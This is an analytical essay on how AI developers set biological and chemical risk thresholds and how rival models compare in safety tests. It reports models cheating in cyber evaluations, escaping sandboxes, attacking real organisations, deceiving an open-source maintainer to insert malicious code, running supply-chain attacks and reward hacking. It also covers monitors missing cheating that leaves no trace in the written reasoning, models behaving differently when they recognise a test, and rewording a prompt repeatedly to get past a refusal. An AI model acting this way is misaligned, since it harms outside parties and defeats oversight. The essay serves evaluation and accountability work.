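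Google DeepMind has a single Critical Capability Level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, called "CBRN uplift level 1". Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), a model reaches this level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". In April 2026 the company added a lower Tracked Capability Level, for attacks that could do significant but not severe harm.

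Google DeepMind also sets an alert threshold, meant to warn that a model may reach the Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment. When a model sets off the alert, the company examines how close the model is to the level and draws up a response. It usually adds safeguards, but it can also move the alert threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the level. A model that reaches the level needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind also recommends protecting the model's weights against insiders and well-funded criminals.

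xAI took a different approach. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the company said it would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. It had built the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) had earlier floated a limit on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical laboratory questions. The draft gave 15% as an example, below the 22.1% that expert virologists averaged.

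xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, contains neither limit. xAI says it "may utilize public and internal benchmarks", but names none for biology or chemistry. It weighs the results against risk tiers and safety margins, without giving their values, and then makes an overall judgement. Outsiders could have checked the old limit with a similar set of questions, but the new framework contains nothing comparable for them to check.

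The old limit still couldn't show how capable a model was, because refusals and ignorance both lower the answer rate. It was also a loose limit on refusals. If each rewording of a question had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 14 rewordings would succeed with probability

1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 51%.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. But a low answer rate on single questions is weak evidence of whether an attacker who keeps trying would get an answer.

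### Similar words, different baselines

The lower thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind look much alike. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes an emerging consensus among the industry association's member companies on a core biosafety threshold. The details could still lead developers to classify the same model differently.

The companies compare their models with different baselines. OpenAI's baseline for High is the tools of 2021, while Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. For CB-2, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team has a 1% chance of making a weapon without generative AI, 2% with a 2023 model and 4% with a new one. The new model quadruples the team's chance on Google DeepMind's baseline and doubles it on Anthropic's. An assessor who considered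 a threefold increase dangerous would therefore judge the model dangerous on Google DeepMind's baseline but not on Anthropic's.

The developers also differ in how much harm they require. xAI's 2025 framework used the definition in California law, under which a catastrophe is an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic says its policy doesn't follow any statutory definition and concerns harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A nerve agent attack that killed 60 people would meet California's definition but fall far short of Anthropic's. Google DeepMind gives no figure for "severe".

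A label's meaning can change even within one company. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs", according to the version history in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It revised its threshold for novel weapons again on 26 May 2026, to fit the threat it was most concerned about. Claude Mythos Preview came out before that revision and Mythos 5.2 after it, so "below the novel-weapons threshold" doesn't mean exactly the same thing for the two models.

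### The first classifications, in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 protections. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for CBRN uplift level 1, and it added safeguards without concluding that the model had reached the level itself.

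Within about ten weeks, three companies had much the same doubt about their best models but recorded it differently. OpenAI put its model in the High category, while Google DeepMind's model formally stayed below the threshold. Someone who saw only those two results would think OpenAI's model was more dangerous, although both companies had in effect said they weren't sure.

xAI released Grok 4 in July without a system card and published one in late August. Grok 4 scored well above the expert average on the virology test. xAI described filters for biological and chemical topics but gave the model no capability label, since it had none to give. A missing label at xAI therefore didn't mean that the model was less capable than its labelled rivals.

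### The latest classifications

In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities, a stronger claim than it made about Opus 4. It also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of CB-2. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic again decided against CB-2 for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

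| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | CB-1: helps novices with known weapons. CB-2: replaces rare experts for new ones | High: helps novices with known threats. Critical: helps experts with new ones, or works without people | CBRN uplift level 1: helps low- to medium-resourced actors do severe harm | No published number since June 2026. Before that, under 1 in 20 restricted questions answered |
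| Status | Mythos 5.1 (September 2026): CB-1, not CB-2. Mythos 5.2 (November 2026): not CB-2 | ChatGPT agent (July 2025): High, as a precaution | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025): alert threshold reached | Grok 4.20 (April 2026): no named level to assign |
| Tests published | Exercises with expert teams | Written questions and laboratory troubleshooting | Early-warning tests of CBRN knowledge | Refusal rates and resistance to jailbreak templates |
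| Safeguards claimed | Classifiers, a less capable fallback model, vetted access | Refusal training, automated monitoring, account bans | Extra safeguards for Deep Think, chosen case by case | Refusal training, system prompts, topic filters |
| Outside testing | AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested Mythos 5.2, but not necessarily on biology | SecureBio and AISI | Outside experts "as needed" | Unnamed evaluators for Grok 4.20, LatchBio for Grok 4.6 |
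| Undisclosed | The result that would trigger CB-2 | The score that separates High from lower levels | The value of the alert threshold | Any numerical limit, and the value of its risk tiers |

The OpenAI and Google DeepMind entries are from 2025, and the xAI status is from April 2026. All three companies have since released newer models, so the table doesn't give the status of GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon or Grok 4.7.

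Two models with the same classification can carry different risks even when equally capable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards. Mythos has looser biology safeguards, and organisations doing biomedical research must apply for access through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program.

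Safeguards can also change a great deal while a label stays the same. In August, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Biology blocks then fell by about another 40% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, as reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If Fable 5.1 kept the looser August filters and users asked similar questions throughout, Fable 5.2 would block

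0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09,

or about 9 biology requests for every 100 that Fable 5 blocked at launch.

Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. If the company removed only false alarms, such as the block on a question about sake from FAR.AI's Adam Gleave, the risk has hardly changed and honest biologists are much better off. If some of the removed blocks would have stopped an attacker, the risk has grown, though the CB-1 label would be the same in either case.

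Most of xAI's published evidence concerns refusals. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model refuses almost all harmful requests in chat, even under attack, though xAI's own attacks were single-message templates. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that in LatchBio's tests, Grok 4.6 was better than every other model at refusing disguised hazardous tasks while still completing routine biological work.

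That skill is useful, but it covers only part of what xAI's framework groups together as CBRN risk. FAR.AI found many universal chemical jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 but no biology ones, a difference that a combined label would hide. xAI also received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). That grade is compatible with LatchBio's good result because the index grades companies on their overall safety, while LatchBio tested one model's handling of biology.

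### What the tests can show

Most published biology tests measure knowledge, including the three that xAI named in 2025. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical laboratory skills, using questions with images. In BioLP-bench, a model has to find the one mistake planted in a laboratory protocol.

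A low score on such tests is reassuring if the testers worked hard to bring out the model's best performance, because a model that can't spot a mistake in a protocol probably can't guide a beginner past one. A high score is much harder to interpret, because the beginner still has to obtain materials, handle them properly and notice when something has gone wrong, and the tests don't measure any of that. Once a model beats the experts, the developer can no longer use the test to rule out danger, but the score is also little evidence that the model is dangerous.

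Some developers therefore give people a task and measure how much the model helps. To test Claude Opus 4, Anthropic asked volunteers to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. This kind of test measures uplift more directly than a quiz, but a plan that scores well may still fail in a laboratory.

In the Mythos 5.2 system card, quoted by thezvi, Anthropic describes an exercise in which experts used the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Thirteen of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of 16 in the rare earths scenario said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from their estimate of 8.4 for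 Claude Opus 5.5.

If the participants used all 16 hours, or two working days, the model made them roughly seven times as fast. But both figures are people's estimates of what would have happened without the model, which people often judge poorly. A second group working without the model would have provided a real comparison.

The quality of the work improved less clearly than its speed. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found that the model often cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. For the decision on CB-2, the low feasibility scores matter more than the days saved, because a world-leading specialist helps a weapons team mainly by knowing which ideas will work. On this evidence, the model can't yet replace that judgement.

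### A randomised trial in the laboratory

The best evidence on whether AI helps novices with laboratory work is a trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or the internet alone on a series of laboratory tasks that stand in for steps in producing a virus. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the core sequence of tasks.

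In the AI group 5.2% did so, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. With groups of 77 and 76, those percentages mean 4 people and 5 people. The difference is 1.4 points in favour of the internet, and its standard error is

√(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ 3.8 points.

The 95% interval therefore runs from AI lowering the completion rate by about 9 percentage points to raising it by about 6. This calculation is rough because the counts are so small, but the trial is compatible both with no uplift and with AI nearly doubling a novice's chance of finishing.

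Hong and colleagues also pooled results from the individual tasks, which gives more data than counting the few people who finished. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If a project needed three such steps, and AI helped equally and independently with each, success overall would be 2.7 times as likely. At the ends of the interval, the overall factor would be about 0.4 or 18, provided that no step's success rate reached 100%. A developer could cite this trial as evidence that the danger is small, and a critic could reply that it doesn't rule out a large effect.

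The trial gives no basis for ranking developers because it compared AI with the internet rather than one company's model with another's. It was also far too small to compare developers. A trial would need about 430 people per group, or more than 1,700 for four developers, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between completion rates of 5% and 10%. The models date from mid-2025, before any of the current flagships. Because the participants were novices, the result is relevant to CB-1 and High, but hardly at all to CB-2 or Critical.

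### Do the companies' reports support their conclusions?

In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, published *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He argued that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported test results that often looked strong, then concluded that the model was not dangerous without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. When a model beats experts on a virology test, readers need to know why the company was reassured and what score would have worried it.

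Precautionary classification partly answers this objection. A company that treats its model as High, or as having reached CB-1, has to show that its safeguards work, rather than prove that the model is harmless without them. But the same objection applies to the next threshold. thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 hasn't reached CB-2, yet describes Anthropic's way of deciding as "a function of vibes", because the numbers rise with each model and Anthropic doesn't say which number would mean a model had reached CB-2. He doubts that this method would catch the decisive change in advance.

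The same problem affects Google DeepMind's rules. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk welcomes the new Tracked Capability Level and the stronger security standard, but criticises the thin section on governance and the reliance on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the AI companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Such an assessment shows what a company has promised to do, not whether it classified a particular model correctly.

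The companies have reasons to withhold details. An attacker could use a full account of where a model helps and where it fails to work out which steps to get help with elsewhere. Developers could also train on the questions if they were published, and a good score would then mean little. xAI gave public safety, national security and intellectual property as grounds for redaction in its 2025 framework, and said it might show unredacted versions to vetted testers or government agencies. Anthropic redacts details such as its training methods and the names of some organisations it works with, and aims to have credible outsiders review its risk reports.

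These reasons justify withholding the questions and answers, but a company can still say how many people took part in an exercise, whether there was a control group, and roughly what result would change its conclusion without helping anyone make a weapon. Anthropic gives a different reason for not saying what result would change its conclusion. It says the field is moving too fast for it to specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

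This has some merit, because a fixed score can become meaningless as tests go out of date. Grok 4's knowledge went well beyond xAI's example of a 15% virology limit, but its risk depended on its filters, so the limit would have been a poor guide. But a company can revise a published trigger and explain why. If it never publishes one, outsiders can't tell whether a new model stayed below the trigger or the company changed it.

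### Why precautionary labels don't rank models

A precautionary rule makes a label depend on how uncertain the developer is as well as on what the model can do. Suppose that a dangerous capability begins at 100 on some invented scale, and that a developer applies the label unless it is 95% sure that its model is below 100. If its tests give an estimate *x* with a standard error *s*, the developer applies the label when

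x + 1.645 × s ≥ 100.

Model D has an estimate of 90, with a standard error of 10 because the developer did little testing. The left side comes to 106, so Model D gets the label. Model E has an estimate of 95, and thorough testing has reduced the standard error to 2. The left side comes to 98, so Model E doesn't get the label. Yet there is about a 69% chance that Model E is more capable than Model D, if the errors are independent and normally distributed.

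Developers also tolerate different amounts of doubt. A company that applied the label only when a model had probably crossed the threshold would label neither D nor E. The same company can also treat doubt differently at different thresholds. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards to Opus 4 while uncertain whether it had crossed the lower threshold. It was also uncertain whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed the CB-2 threshold, but did not treat the model as having crossed it. Anthropic may have had less doubt about Mythos 5.1, but a reader can't tell from the phrase "some uncertainty".

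A threshold also puts every model above it into one group. In May 2025, Anthropic treated Opus 4 as above its lower threshold as a precaution. By September 2026, it judged that Mythos 5.1 actually had the capability. Both models fall between the lower threshold and the higher one.

Precaution is still reasonable, because Gleave estimates that safeguards take about a year to prepare. A company that waited for proof would release a dangerous model with unfinished safeguards. Treating an early label as an admission that a model is unusually dangerous would also punish the more careful developer and give others a reason to test less or to sound more certain than they are.

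A company's labels are more informative when compared with its own earlier ones. Anthropic first said it could not rule out that a model had reached the lower threshold, and later said that a model had reached it, which is evidence of growing capability. A decision that a later model had reached CB-2 would be stronger evidence, provided Anthropic had not changed the definition.

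## Harmful actions nobody asked for: the same tests on rival models

The biology and chemistry thresholds mostly concern how much a model would help people who want to do harm. A model can also do harm its user doesn't want, by taking an unauthorised action while it works. OpenAI treats this as a separate danger. For models with GPT-6 Astra's cyber skills, it wants safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself.

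Suppose two equally capable models each do a million tasks a year with tools and permissions that could do damage, and people or filters stop 90% of the harmful actions. If the first model takes a harmful action in 1 task in 10,000 and the second in 1 in 100,000, ten harmful actions a year get through from the first and one from the second, a difference that a capability test would not reveal.

### Where differences in conduct come from

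Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training reinforces whatever behavior scored well. If a shortcut scored well, the model can become more likely to take shortcuts. Each company chooses its own tasks, scoring rules and training in good conduct, so two equally skilled models can still differ in how likely they are to take harmful actions to finish a task.

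Similarly capable models from the same developer can behave differently. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during cyber tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet, while an internal research model of roughly equal capability stopped once it realised that its surroundings were real.

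The contrast is less clear than it looks because the research model usually continued the attack when Anthropic restarted it from points in the same transcript, so stopping may have been luck. Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident is more informative because it allows many runs. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of them, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's conduct, but it found that more training in good conduct reduced one part of the problem, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified carrying on.

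### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic tested for flattery of users, whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests and oversight (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*).

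Neither company's models did better overall. In OpenAI's tests for scheming, meaning covert action against the wishes of developers or users, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates. Opus 4 schemed more often when it reasoned before answering, and o4-mini did about as badly. The Claude models were best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it, slightly ahead of o3. But o3 and o4-mini resisted jailbreaks better, although in one scenario Claude did as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automated grader. On difficult factual questions, Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while the two OpenAI models answered more often and made more things up.

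In Anthropic's tests, o3 was better aligned than Opus 4, meaning it behaved more as its developers and users would want. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* says the other three OpenAI models often raised more concerns than either Claude model. Those three were also the most likely to go along with malicious requests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*. The differences between o3 and o4-mini, both from OpenAI, therefore mattered at least as much as the differences between the companies.

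Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model to keep them from interfering with the tests. The results therefore show how the models themselves behaved, not what a customer would have seen with every safeguard in place.

The design of one of OpenAI's tests also favoured Claude. OpenAI's testers had found conversations that made particular models fail, and the company replayed them to the other models. Suppose that two models each fail in 10% of all conversations, independently of each other. If testers keep only the conversations in which the first model failed, it will fail all of them and the second will fail only 10%. OpenAI acknowledged that Claude's good result was expected for this reason, and it warned against drawing sweeping conclusions from the exercise.

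### How often models cheated in AISI's cyber tests

In July 2026, AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which compares five newer models. It counts a shortcut as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or against its rules. The capture-the-flag tasks require models to hack, but only the intended target. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. An automated monitor read the record of each run, and AISI treats the counts as a lower bound because the monitor may have missed some cases.

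The rates below come from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and the figure of 475 runs per model comes from The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The intervals assume the runs were independent.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 11.0% to 17.2% |
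| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 9.6% to 15.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 8.5% to 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 6.5% to 11.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 5.4% to 10.2% |

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are the most useful pair to compare because their cyber skills were indistinguishable in AISI's earlier tests. GPT-5.5's cheating rate was 3.6 percentage points higher, but the 95% interval runs from 0.2 points lower to 7.3 points higher. Pooling each company's models gives a cheating rate of 12.7% for OpenAI and 8.4% for Anthropic. The interval for that 4.3-point gap is 1.8 to 6.8 points, so OpenAI's models seem to cheat more often than Anthropic's.

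But the runs probably weren't independent. AISI's task set contains 95 tasks, and 475 runs is five attempts at each. If a task has an obvious shortcut, the same model is likely to take it more than once. If the correlation between attempts at the same task were 0.5, five attempts would provide about as much information as 1.7 independent runs, and the interval for the gap between the companies could widen to roughly 0 to 9 points.

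The monitor may also have caught a larger share of the cheating by one company's models than by the other's. It read the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, and Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases. If the monitor caught 90% of the cheating by OpenAI's models and 60% by Anthropic's, the true rates would both be about 14%. But the monitor could instead have missed more of the cheating by OpenAI's models, since AISI lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

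Written reasoning is an unreliable sign of cheating. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that 72% of cheating episodes include an explicit written rationale, so more than a quarter do not. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. Asking the models afterwards didn't work well either, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

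A single rate also lumps together very different kinds of cheating. The OpenAI models mostly attacked systems other than the target or searched the internet for answers, while the Claude models mostly got around the restrictions of their sandbox, the isolated environment in which they ran. Attacking the wrong computer could do real damage, whereas looking up an answer only spoils the test. In the most serious case AISI describes, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own test systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

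AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and concluded that training methods, including training in good conduct, substantially affect cheating. The table is consistent with this, since GPT-5.4 was a weaker hacker than GPT-5.5 but cheated slightly more, and Mythos Preview was among the strongest hackers but cheated least. But five models are too few to rule out a moderate link, and AISI points out that more capable models could do more damage even if they don't cheat more often.

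Different tests can rank even the same company's models differently. METR (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating on its software tasks than any other public model tested with the same harness. In AISI's study, however, Sol ranked below GPT-5.4. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, so its finding about Sol is unlikely to be exaggerated.

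### Nineteen actions on the live internet

A week after publishing the cheating study, AISI discovered a much more serious case in its own tests. It had run seven models 122 times on two simulated networks, with open internet access and the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, which occurred in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

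In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

The models should be compared by runs rather than actions, because one run can produce many actions. Mythos 5's 17 actions came from 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and Sol's two came from 1 of its 35 (3%). If the runs were independent, a difference at least this unlikely would arise by chance about 2% of the time under Fisher's exact test.

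The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and material it had left behind. AISI says most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained line of activity. If only four of Mythos 5's nine runs would have gone wrong without that agent's help, the chance figure rises from 2% to about 37%.

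The set-up may also have affected the two models unequally. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. If Mythos 5 had more of these runs than Sol, that would explain part of the gap. It can't explain everything, since agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. The agents had also not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet", according to the AISI technical report quoted by Pinsent Masons.

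The other five models took no unsanctioned actions, but they were tested in only 44 runs in total, or about nine each. A model that takes such an action in one run in ten would have about a 39% chance of taking none in nine runs.

Anthropic's replications support the view that Mythos 5 behaved unusually badly, because it was more prone than the other models tested to act against outsiders or leave its sandbox. They don't show how Sol would have behaved in the same situation.

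### Supply-chain attacks in a simulation

AISI then built a safer version of the problem with a simulated internet. It tested three OpenAI models for unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were again off.

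The percentages are consistent with 14 attacks in 48 runs of one model and 3 in 48 runs of the other. If those are the counts, the 95% confidence interval for the 23-point gap is about 8 to 37 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Skill could explain some of the gap between Astra and Sol. A model completes an attack only if it attempts one and succeeds, and Astra is far better at hacking. It solved a hardened simulated network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If both models had attempted attacks in 40% of runs, success rates of 73% for Astra and 16% for Sol would produce the published figures with no difference in willingness. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often, so the models probably differed in conduct as well as skill.

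Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the other models did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In supervised work, a person could have said no. The 29.2% figure may therefore overstate the danger for a customer who answers such questions and be more accurate for one who leaves the model running overnight. Astra still occasionally completed attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

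OpenAI's own tests put the two models in the opposite order. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both findings could be correct, since a model can behave better on average across many situations but worse in a dangerous one. OpenAI later added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

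AISI's simulation can't rank developers, because all three models came from OpenAI.

### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, from December 2026, is the widest comparison across developers. It covers 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Another measures resistance to hidden instructions (prompt injection), which CAISI also used in its hijacking tests.

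OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates of reward hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest, 0.8%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1%. The rate was 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst.

The test has only 25 scenarios, so each one is worth four points. A single scenario in which the Claude models nearly always cheated could account for their whole gap with Astra. Grok 4.7 trails Astra by 50 points, so it must have done worse in at least 13 scenarios, which is much harder to attribute to one badly chosen scenario.

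Google's models resisted prompt injection best. Attackers with up to 15 attempts compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, and Anthropic's models did almost as well. Attackers succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

Even the best of these figures depends on the number of attempts. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, then for Gemini 4 Carbon

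1 − (1 − p)^15 = 0.025,

which makes *p* about 0.17%. An attacker with 100 attempts would then succeed about 16% of the time. Sustained pressure also weakened chemical and biological safeguards in the tracker's tests. A buyer should therefore ask how many attempts a score covers before comparing it with another.

Gray Swan says it pays for the public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it isn't disinterested. Its *Latest News* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the users of its security platform, and Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises tests that developers can use before a release. Its researchers also wrote a paper on prompt injection with government testers and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They ran a large public competition for the paper (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

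These ties don't mean the results are wrong. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the benchmarks, and its own model still came last on prompt injection. However, a customer that has trained its model against Gray Swan's attacks may do well on tests built in the same style. That training can make the model safer, but its score would then overstate how well it resists attackers who use other methods.

### Why the order changes

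OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each had the best result on at least one of these tests.

| Test | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, cheating | Claude Mythos Preview, 7.8% | GPT-5.4, 14.1% |
| AISI, live internet (the two models that overstepped) | GPT-5.6 Sol, 1 of 35 runs | Claude Mythos 5, 9 of 43 runs |
| Gray Swan, reward hacking | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% (highest figure reported) |
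| Gray Swan, prompt injection | Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% |

Much of the change in rankings comes from testing different models. Anthropic goes from best to worst between the first two rows, but those rows cover two different models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Google is at the bottom of one Gray Swan test with a Flash model and at the top of the other with its flagships. The tests also measure different behaviors. A model that never follows hidden instructions in an email may still exploit a faulty scoring program, because ignoring a stranger's instructions is different from passing up an easy way to finish its own task.

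How often a model recognises a test can also affect its results, which AISI calls the main limitation of its supply-chain study. A model that suspects a test might behave better because it expects to be graded, or worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake. In Anthropic's replications, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

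Suppose, with invented numbers, that Models F and G both take a harmful action in 20% of runs that they believe are simulated and in 2% of runs that they believe are real. Model F recognises 90% of simulations and Model G only 30%. Their measured rates will be

Model F: 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 2% = 18.2%

Model G: 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 2% = 7.4%.

Model F looks more than twice as dangerous, but if both models always recognise real work as real, they are equally safe in use.

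A model's stated belief that it is in a simulation doesn't establish how it would act in a real setting either. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Safeguards are another reason a ranking of models may not hold for products. AISI tested with the cyber classifiers off, and good classifiers can make a badly behaved model fairly safe to sell. Anthropic calculates that Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked its three main incidents, and that the classifiers for autonomous work in its coding product would have blocked two of them. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also treated the model's claims about a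 simulation as true.

### Whether the incidents of 2026 can rank developers

Real incidents avoid the problem of artificial tests, and several occurred in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cyber test and into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into three organisations' systems, and later added a fourth. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second outside tester announced further cases involving both companies' models on the same day as AISI. Help Net Security reports that Australia's prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and reached non-public files.

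Counting these cases would treat very different events as equal. Semafor points out that the models made no obvious attempt to deceive people in the incidents the companies had disclosed by early August. In AISI's test, however, Mythos 5 made extended attempts to deceive people.

Incident counts also have to be divided by the number of transcripts searched, and the resulting rate depends heavily on which transcripts are included. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents made up of six runs, or about one run in 23,500. It later searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found seven such runs in all, or about one in 69 million. The first rate is more useful for comparison because the model had no opportunity to attack anyone in most of the later transcripts. A rival's rate would be comparable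 only if the rival had counted the same kind of run.

Some models had more opportunity to cause harm than others, for reasons unrelated to the models themselves. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner, and Anthropic believes they wouldn't have happened if the partner's environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. If so, a company with the same model and a more careful partner would have had no such incidents to disclose.

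Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January, but the company found it only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR's independent investigation. Its public record would look better if it had stopped after the first search. Its account of the incidents also became more critical. In July, Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had said they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it also blamed recklessness and biased reasoning. Comparing one company's first statement with another's full investigation would make the company that investigated more thoroughly look worse.

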